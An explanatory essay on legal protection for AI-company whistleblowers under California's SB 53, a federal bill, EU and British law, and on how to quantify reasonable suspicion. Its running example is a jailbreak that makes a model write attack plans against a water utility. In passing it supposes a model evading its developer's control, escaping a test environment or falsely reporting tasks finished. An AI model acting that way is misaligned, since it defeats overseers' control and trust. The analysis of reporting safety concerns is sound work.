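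Suppose a covered employee misreads a log and honestly concludes that a model has evaded its developer's control. They report this through the channel, and a manager recognises their writing style and fires them. If a judge finds that any careful reader would have understood the log, the employee loses the case. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to identify who made a report, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid them from trying.

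The gap leaves only people with poor grounds unprotected, because employees who make a reasonable mistake still have protection. But employees must decide whether to report before they know what a judge would think of their grounds, so the gap may also deter people with good grounds. Good faith also doesn't remove the casualty threshold, so someone who honestly fears at most 30 deaths doesn't meet the terms of the channel.

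The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that the bill already contained the two standards in March 2025, so they didn't result from the last-minute bargaining.

### How "critical risk" became "catastrophic risk"

In the March version of the bill, any employee could report a "critical risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work would kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm did not have to come from a single incident, and a cyberattack counted whether or not a human directed it. The bill also protected reports that the developer had misled others about how it managed critical risk.

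A later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, already used the term "catastrophic risk". According to the San Francisco Public Press, lawmakers made the largest cuts to the whistleblower provisions between 2 and 5 September, when they limited the danger clause to employees in safety roles. Wiener later said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his office declined to say who took part in the negotiations.

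The final text covers some concerns that the March version did not, and leaves out others. A danger of 80 deaths in one nerve-agent attack is now large enough to count, though it was too small in March. The 200 hospital deaths would probably have counted in March, when the bill had no single-incident rule. So would our tester's fear about the water utility, if an attack could have seriously harmed more than 100 people. The final text requires only that the company's work "materially contribute" to the harm rather than "result in" it, which is easier to believe when a human attacker does most of the damage. Employees can also now report any breach of SB 53's transparency duties, not just misleading statements.

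### Reports and lawsuits so far

The public can't yet know how many people have reported anything under SB 53, because employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests and the Attorney General's anonymized annual summaries don't begin until 2027. No retaliation lawsuit under SB 53 seems to have become public.

The closest case is Devin Kim's. Kim, a former xAI engineer, says he lost his job for raising concerns about Grok. He says a co-founder dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on safety to the company's leaders. SB 53 was not yet in force. In June 2026 he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). His complaint says that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that the company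 would commit unlawful acts, from stirring up discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. That wording presents a warning about danger as a prediction that the company will break the law, which suits a law that protects only reports of illegality.

### The federal bill

Senator Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would protect employees and contractors, including former ones, who report conduct that they "reasonably believe" to be a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. The bill has no casualty threshold. Its text requires a reasonable belief, although Luskin describes it as requiring only good faith.

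The bill would also protect reports of any security lapse that "could potentially" allow someone to steal advanced AI technology. This requirement is much easier to meet. An employee who found that a model could help make nerve gas would have to show that someone was in danger, but an employee who found the model's weights on an unlocked server would not.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want to remove the words "failure to appropriately respond". They argue that these words would require an employee to establish both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so an employer could claim that almost anything it had done was appropriate. The bill takes its phrase about danger from the Whistleblower Protection Act, which doesn't require an employee to show that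 the response was inadequate.

"Double burden" is a fair description, though the employee would only have to reasonably believe both things, not prove them. Our tester could probably meet both requirements, since the manager attributed the bad runs to chance and ordered no more tests. The tester's claim would be weaker if the manager had ordered five more runs, even though the danger would be the same.

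The wording causes a worse problem for the first person to report a danger. A tester who finds a danger on Monday and tells a manager on Tuesday has little reason to believe that the company has already failed to respond. Read literally, the bill might not protect this report, even though it gives the company a chance to act. Deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, would solve this.

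Grassley introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and the Senate referred it to a committee. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. Congress had not passed either by July 2026, when Gitau and colleagues published their proposed amendments.

### New York and Illinois

Some general state laws are easier to satisfy than SB 53. New York's protects workers who reasonably believe there is "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It extends to contractors, and according to LawAI it can cover significant harm to a single person. When legislators passed the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, in 2025, it had its own protections for employees and contractors. The San Francisco Public Press reports that under the version the governor signed that December, the state will rely on its general law instead.

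Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law inspired by SB 53, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026). LawAI explains that the state's general law already protects any employee with a "good faith belief" that the employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. The employee who honestly misread a log might therefore have protection in Illinois but not in California or New York. The testers who feared 30 deaths and 200 separate deaths could qualify for protection in both New York and Illinois, if a judge found the danger specific enough. However, most people who work on frontier models are in California.

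| Law | Object of belief | Strength of belief | Who is covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general law | Any breach of law, including SB 53 | Reasonable cause to believe | All employees |
| SB 53, danger clause | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Reasonable cause to believe | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents |
| SB 53, internal channel (access only) | The same danger, or a breach of SB 53's duties | Good faith | The same employees, at large frontier developers |
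| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Breach of federal law, failure to respond to a danger, or security lapse | Reasonable belief | Current and former employees and contractors |
| New York's general law | Substantial and specific danger, among other things | Reasonable belief | Employees and contractors |
| Illinois's general law | Substantial and specific danger, among other things | Good faith | All employees |

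Congress could change what Californians can report. In June 2026 two House members released a draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Anthropic has promised to rewrite that part. If Congress overrode a company's duty to follow its published framework, our tester could no longer report a breach of that duty, and the danger that remained wouldn't count under SB 53.

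## What do European and British law ask of an employee who only suspects?

In the European Union, an employee can get legal protection for reporting a mere suspicion that someone has breached the law. In Britain, the employee needs a reasonable belief but can report a danger even if no law has been broken. Our tester has three alarming runs out of 40 and doesn't know whether anyone has done wrong, so the best way to report them would be different in Paris and in London.

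### Suspicion and belief in the Whistleblower Directive

The EU's main law on the subject is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), known as the Whistleblower Directive. A directive sets minimum rules that each member state must write into its own law, though a state can offer more protection. The Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law in listed areas such as product safety, consumer protection and network security. It protects employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and people who work for suppliers. A tester at an outside evaluation company, whom SB 53's danger clause does not cover, could therefore rely on it.

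The Directive protects people who report "information on breaches". In the current text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, that phrase includes "reasonable suspicions" about breaches that have occurred or are "very likely to occur". But Article 6 requires that, when making the report, the person had "reasonable grounds to believe" that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope.

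These two rules are compatible if we separate the facts in a report from what they might mean. Someone who only suspects a breach may not have grounds to believe that there was one, but can still have grounds to believe the facts behind the suspicion. Our tester has excellent grounds to believe that the model wrote three attack plans, that the company's safety framework sometimes requires more testing, and that the manager ordered none. Those facts support a suspicion that the company broke the law, and the tester can report both truthfully. If Article 6 required a belief in the breach itself, the words "including reasonable suspicions" would have no effect.

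The recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, support this reading. Recital 43 extends protection to people who "do not provide positive evidence but raise reasonable concerns or suspicions", but not to those who report "unsubstantiated rumours and hearsay". Under recital 32, people who report something inaccurate by honest mistake keep their protection. The recital also treats a reporter's motives as irrelevant, so a tester who would like to see a rival's project delayed can still be protected for reporting a real concern about it.

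Sean McLaughlin, the Washington police officer who could not say who had told him about the threat to the mall, would probably not have been protected under recital 43 either. It is less clear how a court would treat an engineer who hears about the three runs from the tester and reports them. The report would be hearsay in the ordinary sense, but it would be hard to call unsubstantiated if the engineer can name the tester, the prompt and the date.

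The tester's wording could decide whether the report meets Article 6. A tester who writes "The company has broken the AI Act" is asserting a breach that they may not have grounds to believe happened. They could instead write "The company ran no more tests after these three results, and I suspect that the Act required them", which states only what they know and suspect.

The words "very likely" restrict reports about the future. The company has set a release date, so the release is very likely, and the only doubt is whether it would breach a rule. The case is weaker for an employee who fears that the company might abandon its tests next year if a competitor gets ahead, because the event itself is uncertain.

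The Directive also gives employees some freedom to check a suspicion before reporting it. They are not liable for how they obtained the information unless they committed a crime, such as hacking, to get it. Recital 92 gives the example of someone who reads a co-worker's emails or opens files they don't normally use at work. To disclose the information, they also need reasonable grounds to think that doing so is necessary to reveal the breach. An authority may need the jailbreak to reproduce the tester's result, but not the company's unrelated training methods.

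### Article 87 of the AI Act

Before August 2026, the tester would have had to fit the concern into one of the Directive's listed areas. Article 87 of the EU's AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*), which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies the Directive to reports of any infringement of the Act. The European Commission had warned that protection against retaliation would not automatically apply to reports about the AI Act before that date, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Anthropic published its account of the break-ins three days before the change, and an employee in Europe who had reported them that spring could not have relied on Article 87.

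The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments, also on EUR-Lex, postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as choosing job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. They did not postpone Article 87, which still applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended text, which does not list Article 87 among the exceptions to that date.

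The postponement still affects what people can report. Suppose an employee discovers in December 2026 that a hiring system's training data falls short of the standard for high-risk systems. The company hasn't breached that standard, because it won't apply for another year. The employee might have to argue that a breach is very likely once the standard applies, or that the system already breaks another law, such as one against discrimination.

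The duties that matter most to our tester were not postponed. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and keep the models secure. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives an example of a report that Article 87 covers, in which an employee reveals that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. Our tester could report a suspicion that the company had failed to assess a serious risk. The tester's fear didn't count under SB 53's danger clause because a human would direct the attack, but Article 55 has no such restriction.

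### Dangers that breach no rule

The Directive protects only reports of breaches, so an employee who is certain that a model is dangerous, but also that the company has met every legal duty, has nothing to report under it.

The Directive defines a breach broadly enough to include conduct that is formally lawful but defeats "the object or the purpose" of a rule. For example, a company might split one training run into two on paper so that neither reaches the amount of computing at which the AI Act presumes a systemic risk. An employee could report this even if each run, taken alone, complied with the Act.

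Article 55 also makes it easier to link a danger to a breach, because a severe danger in a released model often raises the question of whether the developer assessed it properly. The link is harder to make for models that a company uses only in its own research, because the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Someone who watches an unreleased model break out of its test environment could have overwhelming evidence of danger and still struggle to name a breach. The Directive lets member states protect reports on other subjects, so whether that person is protected may depend on the country.

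### Information that "tends to show" a danger

Britain left the EU before the deadline for putting the Directive into national law and has its own rules in the Employment Rights Act 1996. The Court of Appeal's *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018) sets out the main test. To be protected, a worker must disclose information which, in the worker's reasonable belief, "tends to show" a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, environmental damage, a danger to "the health or safety of any individual", or the concealment of any of these. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list, but this doesn't affect our tester's case.

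In Britain, an employee can report a danger to even one person, whether or not anyone has broken a law. The tester who feared 30 deaths in one attack and the tester who feared five deaths in each of 40 hospitals both had trouble with SB 53, but they could report those dangers under British law.

"Tends to show" is also weaker than "shows". The tester needs to believe that the transcripts point towards a danger, but can accept that further tests might explain them away. The British test resembles the Directive in this respect, since a worker can firmly believe that the evidence points to a problem without firmly believing that the problem exists.

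When the danger is in the future, the information must tend to show that someone's safety is "likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal read "likely" as more probable than not. The employee had seen only a risk that a company would break employment law, and the tribunal held that this was not enough.

If a tribunal applied that reading to our tester, the result would depend heavily on what has to be likely. The Act requires only that people are likely to be endangered, not that they are likely to be harmed. This helps the tester, because hardly any tester could say that an attack on a water utility was more probable than not. If the model gives attackers workable plans, everyone who drinks the utility's water is in some danger from the day the model is released. The tester's main difficulty is the colleague's view that two of the plans would fail, because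 plans that don't work endanger nobody.

Since 2013 the worker must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Hoskins's *Testing beliefs* describes *Chesterton v Nurmohamed*, in which the Court of Appeal interpreted this requirement generously. A manager at an estate agency complained that false accounts were reducing the commission of about 100 managers, including himself. He won, although he was mainly worried about his own pay. The court suggested looking at how many people the disclosure served, what interests were at stake, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and how prominent the wrongdoer was. A warning about a city's water supply would easily meet the requirement.

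### When a mistaken belief is protected

In *Darnton v University of Surrey* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a worker's information need not be true. It noted that Parliament required a belief that the information is "substantially true" only for certain reports outside the company, and it refused to add that condition to the basic test.

Accuracy still matters as evidence of what the worker believed, especially when the worker claims direct knowledge. If a worker claims to have seen something that never happened, a tribunal will find it hard to accept that the belief was reasonable. A tester who says "I ran this prompt and the model wrote the plan" will struggle to show a reasonable belief if there is no such transcript. An engineer who reported the same thing on the tester's word could more easily have made an honest mistake.

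Darnton's case was about mistaken facts, while the Court of Appeal's *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007) was about a mistake of law. Babula, an American, taught at a London college. In 2004 his students told him that their previous lecturer had split the class into Muslim and non-Muslim groups, taught religion instead of business, and wished for an attack on London like the September 11 attacks. Babula believed the lecturer had committed the crime of inciting racial hatred, and he contacted the CIA and the FBI, and then the police.

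A tribunal chairman threw out the worker's claim against the college, reasoning that the lecturer had at worst incited religious hatred, which was not a crime at the time. The Court of Appeal reversed him. According to Mondaq's *protection when whistle blows but no foul*, Lord Justice Wall agreed with the ruling in Darnton's case that "a belief may be reasonably held and yet be wrong". The belief must be genuine and reasonable, as in American law, but a worker who meets that test doesn't lose protection merely because the conduct turns out to be legal.

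This helps anyone who has to interpret a new and complicated law. An engineer who reasonably thinks that a company's published framework is legally binding could be protected even if a judge later decides that it isn't. The employee in Senn's American example, who didn't know that her workplace had five too few people for the family-leave law to apply, would have a better chance in Britain. In *Bolton School v Evans*, the Employment Appeal Tribunal also refused to expect employees to "anticipate and evaluate all potential defences". Our tester therefore doesn't have to work out every argument the company might make about the word "significant".

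In the Bolton School case, a teacher broke into his school's computer system to prove that it was insecure, and the school disciplined him. The courts held that the school could do so because the Act protects the disclosure of information, not what a worker does to obtain it. A tester who tried an attack plan on a real utility to settle the argument with the colleague would take the same risk and would probably commit a crime.

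### What experts should know

*Korashi v Abertawe Bro Morgannwg University Local Health Board* concerned a doctor who had made allegations about a colleague. The Employment Appeal Tribunal recognised that insiders' views deserve respect because insiders know more than outsiders. But it held that a tribunal must judge a worker's belief by what a person in that worker's position would reasonably think.

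The tribunal imagined a healthy young man who dies on the operating table during treatment for a sports injury. A lay observer could reasonably believe that somebody had been negligent, but an experienced surgeon who knew the risks of the operation and what had happened during it might have no good reason to think so.

A receptionist at an AI company who finds a transcript headed "How to shut down the pumps" could reasonably believe it shows a danger. An evaluator knows that models often write convincing nonsense, and would be expected to check whether the plan names real software and commands that software accepts. After those checks, the evaluator's belief would be much harder to dismiss than the receptionist's. American judges treat expertise similarly under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

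The colleague's disagreement alone shouldn't make the tester's belief unreasonable in Britain either. But if the tester privately came to agree that none of the plans would work, they would no longer hold that belief, so they would not be protected for reporting the plans as a danger.

### Facts and bare allegations

Karen Kilraine managed education projects for a London council. In December 2009 she complained in a letter of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me, including repeated sidelining". In an email the next June, she wrote that her manager had failed to support her when she reported a concern about child protection at a school. The council suspended her while it investigated whether she had made unfounded allegations against colleagues, and later dismissed her. The tribunal found that the reason for the dismissal was redundancy after funding cuts. She also claimed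 that the council had treated her badly because of her disclosures.

The judges in an earlier case had distinguished information, which the Act protects, from allegations, which it doesn't. Their example of an allegation was the general statement that a hospital isn't complying with health and safety requirements. Their example of information was a report that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks and that "sharps were left lying around" yesterday. Tribunals had begun to use the distinction to reject anything that sounded like an accusation.

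The Court of Appeal held that a statement can be both an allegation and a disclosure of information. In the test quoted by Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Law Cases*, it must have "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of showing one of the failures the Act lists. Kilraine's letter failed because "inappropriate behaviour" was too vague. Her email did contain facts, but she had not identified any legal duty that they tended to show the council had broken, according to Kingsley Napley's *No protection for “whistleblowers” who fail to disclose factual information* (2018).

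Context can supply some of the missing facts, but the worker must explain that context when bringing the claim. If our tester emails the manager "This model isn't safe to release", the email may be too vague on its own, but its meaning is obvious if it is a reply to a message with the three transcripts attached. The tester would still do better to write that the model produced plans for attacking a water utility in 3 of 40 runs, that the prompt is attached, and that nobody has run further tests.

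The requirement to state facts suits employees who only suspect something. Those who are unsure often make their reports vaguer, writing that they have "some concerns about the evaluation", because it feels less like an accusation. That removes the facts, which are what the law protects, and leaves the allegation. It would be safer to state the facts exactly and be vague, if at all, only about what they mean.

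### Reports to authorities and the public

Both systems set extra conditions for reports that go further from the employer, but they do it differently.

| Who receives the report | EU Directive | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| The employer | Reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and within the Directive's scope | Reasonable belief that the information tends to show a listed failure and that disclosing it is in the public interest |
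| An authority | The same, with no need to report internally first | Also a reasonable belief that the matter is within that authority's remit, and that the information and any allegation are substantially true |
| The press or the public | Also an earlier external report without appropriate action, or grounds to believe that there may be an imminent danger or that an external report would be risky or futile | Also no personal gain, and disclosure that is reasonable in the circumstances, plus an earlier report, a fear of retaliation or concealment, or an exceptionally serious failure |

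British law requires a stronger belief when the report leaves the company. A worker who tells the employer need only believe that the information tends to show a danger, while one who tells a regulator must also believe that any allegation in the report is substantially true. The Directive requires the same grounds for a report to an authority as for one to the employer. Its additional conditions for going public concern the urgency of the danger and the failure of other routes, and don't require stronger evidence of the breach.

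The European approach seems better suited to uncertain evidence. An authority can often find out whether a suspicion is correct when the employee can't, so there is little reason to require the employee to be surer before reporting to it. There is more reason to do so before publication, which nobody can withdraw if the suspicion proves wrong. But the British rule is less strict than it looks, because workers have to believe only what they allege, and they can keep the allegation narrow.

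To use this rule, an employee must also report to a "prescribed person", an authority that British ministers have listed for the subject of the report. AISI tests AI models, but a tester who wrote to it could use the rule only if the list included AISI for that subject. Reports to any other outsider must meet the stricter conditions for wider disclosures.

### The tester in Paris and in London

If the tester works in Paris and has already told the manager, they can skip the company's hotline and report directly to the EU's AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models and has its own reporting tool. They can do this because the Directive protects reports to EU bodies on the same conditions as reports to national authorities. The report should describe the three runs and state a suspicion that the company hasn't met its duties under Article 55.

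Going public before the release would be harder to justify. An authority normally has up to three months to respond, and the model comes out in eight days, so the tester couldn't wait to see whether the authority acts before the release. The tester would need reasonable grounds to believe that the suspected breach "may constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest", for instance because of "a risk of irreversible damage". The word "may" makes this test easier to meet, as would a plan to let anyone download the model's weights, since the company could never recall them. If the company will instead run the model on its own servers, it can still fix or withdraw it, so the tester has a weaker argument for going to the press first.

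In London, the tester's report to the manager probably qualifies for protection, provided it gave the facts and the tester believes that at least one plan might well work. A report to a suitable prescribed person would also qualify if it alleged that the model had written the plans and that the company had not followed them up. An allegation that the model "can shut down a water supply" would be less likely to qualify, because the tester doesn't know that this is substantially true.

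The conditions for telling a journalist partly favour the tester (*Disclosure in other cases* (2013) sets out an earlier version). The tester has already told the employer much the same thing, which meets one of the alternative conditions. A tribunal would then ask whether the disclosure was reasonable, considering who received it, how serious the problem was and whether it broke a duty of confidentiality to someone else. The chairman in Babula's case thought it reasonable for an American to call the FBI. A tribunal would probably be less sympathetic to a tester who posted a working jailbreak online.

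British law has one more route to protection, for reporting an "exceptionally serious" failure, which doesn't require an earlier report or a fear of retaliation or concealment. An attack on a water supply seems to be the kind of case Parliament meant. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996* (1996), the worker must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, but the failure must actually be "of an exceptionally serious nature". The words "reasonably believes" don't apply to that condition, so a tribunal can decide how serious the failure was. A tester who reasonably but wrongly thought that the plans threatened a whole city could therefore lose protection for calling a newspaper but keep it for telling the manager.

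## How strong is a reasonable suspicion, in numbers?

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects reports of "reasonable suspicions", but neither it nor the British and American laws on reporting set a percentage. A tester who sees a 15% chance that a model is dangerous can't look up whether that is enough. But police officers, bank staff and doctors have worked with low thresholds for decades, and researchers have asked judges and doctors to put numbers on them.

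### Police stops, bank accounts and injured children

Martin McFadden, a Cleveland detective, watched two men take turns walking past a shop window, looking in, turning back to look again, and rejoining the other to talk. Each did this five or six times. McFadden suspected that they were planning an armed robbery. He stopped them and a third man who had spoken to them, patted down their clothes, and found guns on two of the men, including one named Terry.

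Terry argued that the search was illegal because McFadden did not have probable cause, the stronger grounds police need for an arrest. The US Supreme Court ruled against him in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), reprinted in Oregon State University's *Exceptions to the Warrants Rule*. The Court held that an officer must be able to point to "specific and articulable facts" that justify the intrusion. It thought the whole series of acts called for investigation, even though looking in a shop window is innocent by itself.

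Reasonable suspicion allows police to stop someone briefly, and to pat them down if they may be armed. The Court set the threshold low because the intrusion is limited and because an officer who waits for more evidence might get shot. An arrest takes away much more of a person's freedom, so it requires stronger grounds. According to *Unfettered Suspicion and Racialized Policing* (Mejia, 2026), twenty-four American jurisdictions sort police encounters into tiers, usually voluntary conversations, brief detentions and arrests.

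British money-laundering law has an even lower threshold. Mario Da Silva managed coffee bars at King's Cross station and claimed wages for people who weren't working there. The money went into bank accounts that his wife, Hilda, operated. A jury acquitted her of joining in the fraud but convicted her of helping him keep the proceeds while "knowing or suspecting" that he was a criminal. The trial judge had told the jury any "inkling or fleeting thought" would be enough.

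In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction but corrected the judge's definition of suspicion. To suspect something, a person must think there is a possibility, "which is more than fanciful", that it is true. A vague feeling of unease isn't enough. But the suspicion doesn't have to be firm or rest on reasonable grounds, so this threshold lies between a hunch and a reasonable suspicion. The court applied the same test to the current statute, the Proceeds of Crime Act, in *Jacob Gross v R* (2024).

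Under that Act, a suspicion can also oblige bank employees to report a customer to the authorities. A low threshold makes sense because a bank employee sees the payment but not any crime behind it, and the authorities can investigate further. The Court of Appeal quoted Lord Devlin's remark that suspicion "arises at or near the starting point of an investigation", while proof comes at the end.

American doctors must report suspected child abuse, and the usual threshold is reasonable suspicion or "reasonable cause to suspect". Child protection services then look into the case. The threshold is low because a doctor can examine a broken arm but can't visit the home, and a child wrongly sent back there may get hurt again. But a mistaken report is worse for the family than a pat-down is for a pedestrian, since it can start an inquiry into whether the parents are fit to raise their child.

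Our tester would pass all three tests. The tester's position is closest to the doctor's, since both have seen a worrying sign and neither can find its cause alone.

### The percentages that judges and doctors give

In 1981 a law professor sent a questionnaire to every federal trial and appeals judge in the United States, including the Supreme Court justices. It asked how certain, from 0 to 100%, they had to be to meet each of nine legal standards. McCauliff (1982), in *Burdens of Proof*, reports that 195 judges filled it out. The 164 who gave a figure for reasonable suspicion put it at about 30% on average.

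For *How Sure Are You?* (2016), Seltzer, Canan and colleagues put similar questions to 124 judges, nearly all from state courts, at training conferences between 2007 and 2012.

| Standard | Average in McCauliff's survey | Average in Seltzer and colleagues' survey |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | 29.6% | 42.1% |
| Reasonable cause to believe | 40.7% | Not asked |
| Probable cause | 44.5% | 49.7% |
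| Preponderance of the evidence | 55.3% | 54.4% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90.3% | 90.1% |

The averages rise in the expected order, but judges disagreed widely about reasonable suspicion. In the later survey, about 41% of them put it at 30% or less, while 40% put it above 50%. The second group wanted more certainty for a brief police stop than a civil court needs to find against someone. That contradicts the Supreme Court, which has held that reasonable suspicion requires "considerably less" than a preponderance of the evidence, a rule it repeated in *Kansas v. Glover* (2020). The standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average, was 22.5 percentage points for reasonable suspicion and only 7 for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Seltzer and colleagues conclude that the same facts will produce different rulings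 depending on the judge.

California's SB 53 uses the phrase "reasonable cause to believe". McCauliff got figures for this phrase from 166 judges. The figures ranged from 10% to 100%, and 136 of the judges answered 50% or less. They were probably thinking of searches and arrests, so we can't infer from their answers how a California judge will read SB 53. But the answers are a reason for employees not to assume that "believe" means "think more likely than not".

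Doctors disagree at least as much. In spring 2004, Levi and Brown (2005), in *Reasonable suspicion*, surveyed all 2,051 members of the Pennsylvania branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics, and 1,249 replied. The doctors imagined that they had examined an injured child and learned as much as they could, then marked how likely abuse would have to be, from 0 to 100%, before they had a reasonable suspicion. About 35% of them chose a figure between 10% and 35%, 25% chose 40% to 50%, another 25% chose 60% to 70%, and the remaining 15% chose at least 75%. Experienced doctors answered much as trainees did.

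A doctor who sees an injury lists its possible causes from most to least likely. Levi and Brown also asked the doctors how high abuse would have to rank among ten causes for them to reasonably suspect it. Only 12% said first or second, while 47% would accept fifth or lower.

Of the doctors, 85% gave two answers that can't both be right. They commonly required a 50% to 60% probability of abuse for reasonable suspicion, but also accepted abuse as the fourth or fifth most likely cause. If abuse is 60% likely, it must be first on the list, because the other causes share the remaining 40%. The fourth most likely cause can't be more than 25% likely, or the top four would add up to more than 100%. Whether such a doctor reports suspected abuse might depend on how a colleague phrases the question.

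The same confusion exists in Germany, where the law doesn't oblige doctors to report abuse and the threshold is *gewichtige Anhaltspunkte*, or "weighty evidence". Berthold, Clemens and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians*, put the same two questions to 1,581 German paediatricians. About 78% wanted a probability of at least 50%, compared with 68.5% of the Pennsylvanians, but answers varied more within each country than between the two. Only about 9% of the German doctors invited responded, so the German figures are less reliable. Levi and Whitehead (2008), in *Child Abuse Experts Show Wide Variability in Setting the Threshold for Reporting*, surveyed an honor society of child-abuse experts and found that specialists disagree too.

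People do better when they judge a case instead of naming a percentage. In *An experimental look at reasonable suspicion and police discretion*, 396 police officers read about traffic stops based on real appeals. Their judgements of reasonable suspicion depended on the facts and broadly matched the courts' decisions. In a study reported by Contemporary Pediatrics, family doctors and child-abuse experts agreed on whether to suspect abuse in 81% of injury cases. But the family doctors chose not to report 21% of the suspicious injuries that the experts would have reported.

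The phrase "reasonable suspicion" therefore seems to guide people fairly well on which facts matter, but poorly on how probable the problem has to be. An AI company that wanted its staff to apply the phrase consistently would do better to give them a dozen worked cases than a definition. It could also suggest a rough percentage, as Levi recommends for doctors. He says in Relias Media's *'Reasonable suspicion' in suspected child abuse cases* that a ballpark figure would improve agreement, though not make it perfect.

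### When a report is worth making

One of the judges who answered McCauliff's survey complained that a percentage is only the "multiplier", and that a judge doesn't know what to multiply by it. For a report, the missing quantities are how much good it would do if the problem is real and how much harm it would do if the problem isn't.

Call the probability that the problem is real *p*. If it is real, reporting it gains *B*, the harm that the report prevents. If it isn't real, the report is a false alarm and costs *C*, which might include wasted time, a delayed release and damage to a colleague's reputation. Silence gains and costs nothing by comparison. On average, a report is then worth

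*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

The employee should report when this is more than zero, which means that *pB* is greater than *C* − *pC*. Adding *pC* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *C*) > *C*, and so

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Suppose the employee is thinking of asking a colleague. A false alarm takes an hour of the colleague's time, which we can count as a harm of 1, and catching a real fault has a benefit of 50. The threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A report to an outside authority might have a benefit of 100, because the authority, unlike the colleague, can stop a release, but a false alarm there might do a harm of 20. That threshold is 20/120, or about 17%.

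The figures are invented, but the threshold depends only on the ratio between them. If an authority promises to start with a few confidential enquiries, the harm from a false alarm might be 5 instead of 20, and the threshold falls to about 5%. A report is then easier to justify on the same evidence.

Similar reasoning gives a high threshold in criminal law. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person does ten times as much harm as convicting a guilty one does good, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Dhami and colleagues note in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* that theorists have used Blackstone's ratio to put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%. Judges in both surveys gave the same average. McCauliff worked backwards from a threshold of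 95% and concluded that society would free twenty guilty people to avoid convicting one innocent person, though the formula gives 19.

### One warning sign, then another

The employee also has to estimate *p*, which most people do badly. Suppose 2% of AI systems at a certain stage of development have a serious fault. A warning sign, such as a false report that a task is finished, appears in 80% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones. An employee who sees the sign may guess that the system is about 80% likely to be faulty.

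The real figure is much lower, about 14%. Out of 1,000 such systems, 20 are faulty, and 16 of those show the sign. The other 980 are sound, but 98 of them show the sign too. So only 16 of the 114 systems with the sign are faulty. A 14% chance is well above the 2% needed to ask a colleague and just below the 17% needed for an outside report.

The colleague now runs a different test with the same error rates, and a second sign appears. We would expect to see this second sign in 12.8 of the 16 faulty systems that showed the first sign, and in 9.8 of the 98 sound ones. The chance of a fault is now 12.8 out of 22.6, or about 57%, and an outside report is clearly justified. If the second test had found nothing, the chance would have dropped to about 3.5%. The employee could then have decided against an outside report, though it would still have been worthwhile to ask a colleague another question.

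The jump to 57% depends on the two signs being independent, meaning that a sound system that fails the first test is no more likely than any other sound system to fail the second. Suppose instead that both tests use the same scoring program, and a bug in it marks some honest answers as false. Systems that fail the first test because of the bug will tend to fail the second too. If half of the 98 sound systems fail again, the chance of a fault is only about 21%. If 70% of them fail again, it is about 16%, and an outside report is no longer justified. If the second test just reproduces the first one's result, the chance stays at 14%.

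Our tester's three bad runs are good evidence that the jailbreak sometimes works, but weaker evidence that the attack plans would work. If the model's training data wrongly described the water utility's software, all three plans could contain the same mistake. A water engineer's review of one plan would add more to the tester's case than a fourth bad run.

### How sure, and how large a danger

Ruth and Owen work on an AI system that runs a chemical plant. Ruth is 80% sure that the system has a fault in how it handles power cuts. If she is right, the fault creates a 1% chance of an explosion this year. Owen has a faint suspicion, about 1%, that a recent update removed a pressure limit. If he is right, an explosion this year is certain.

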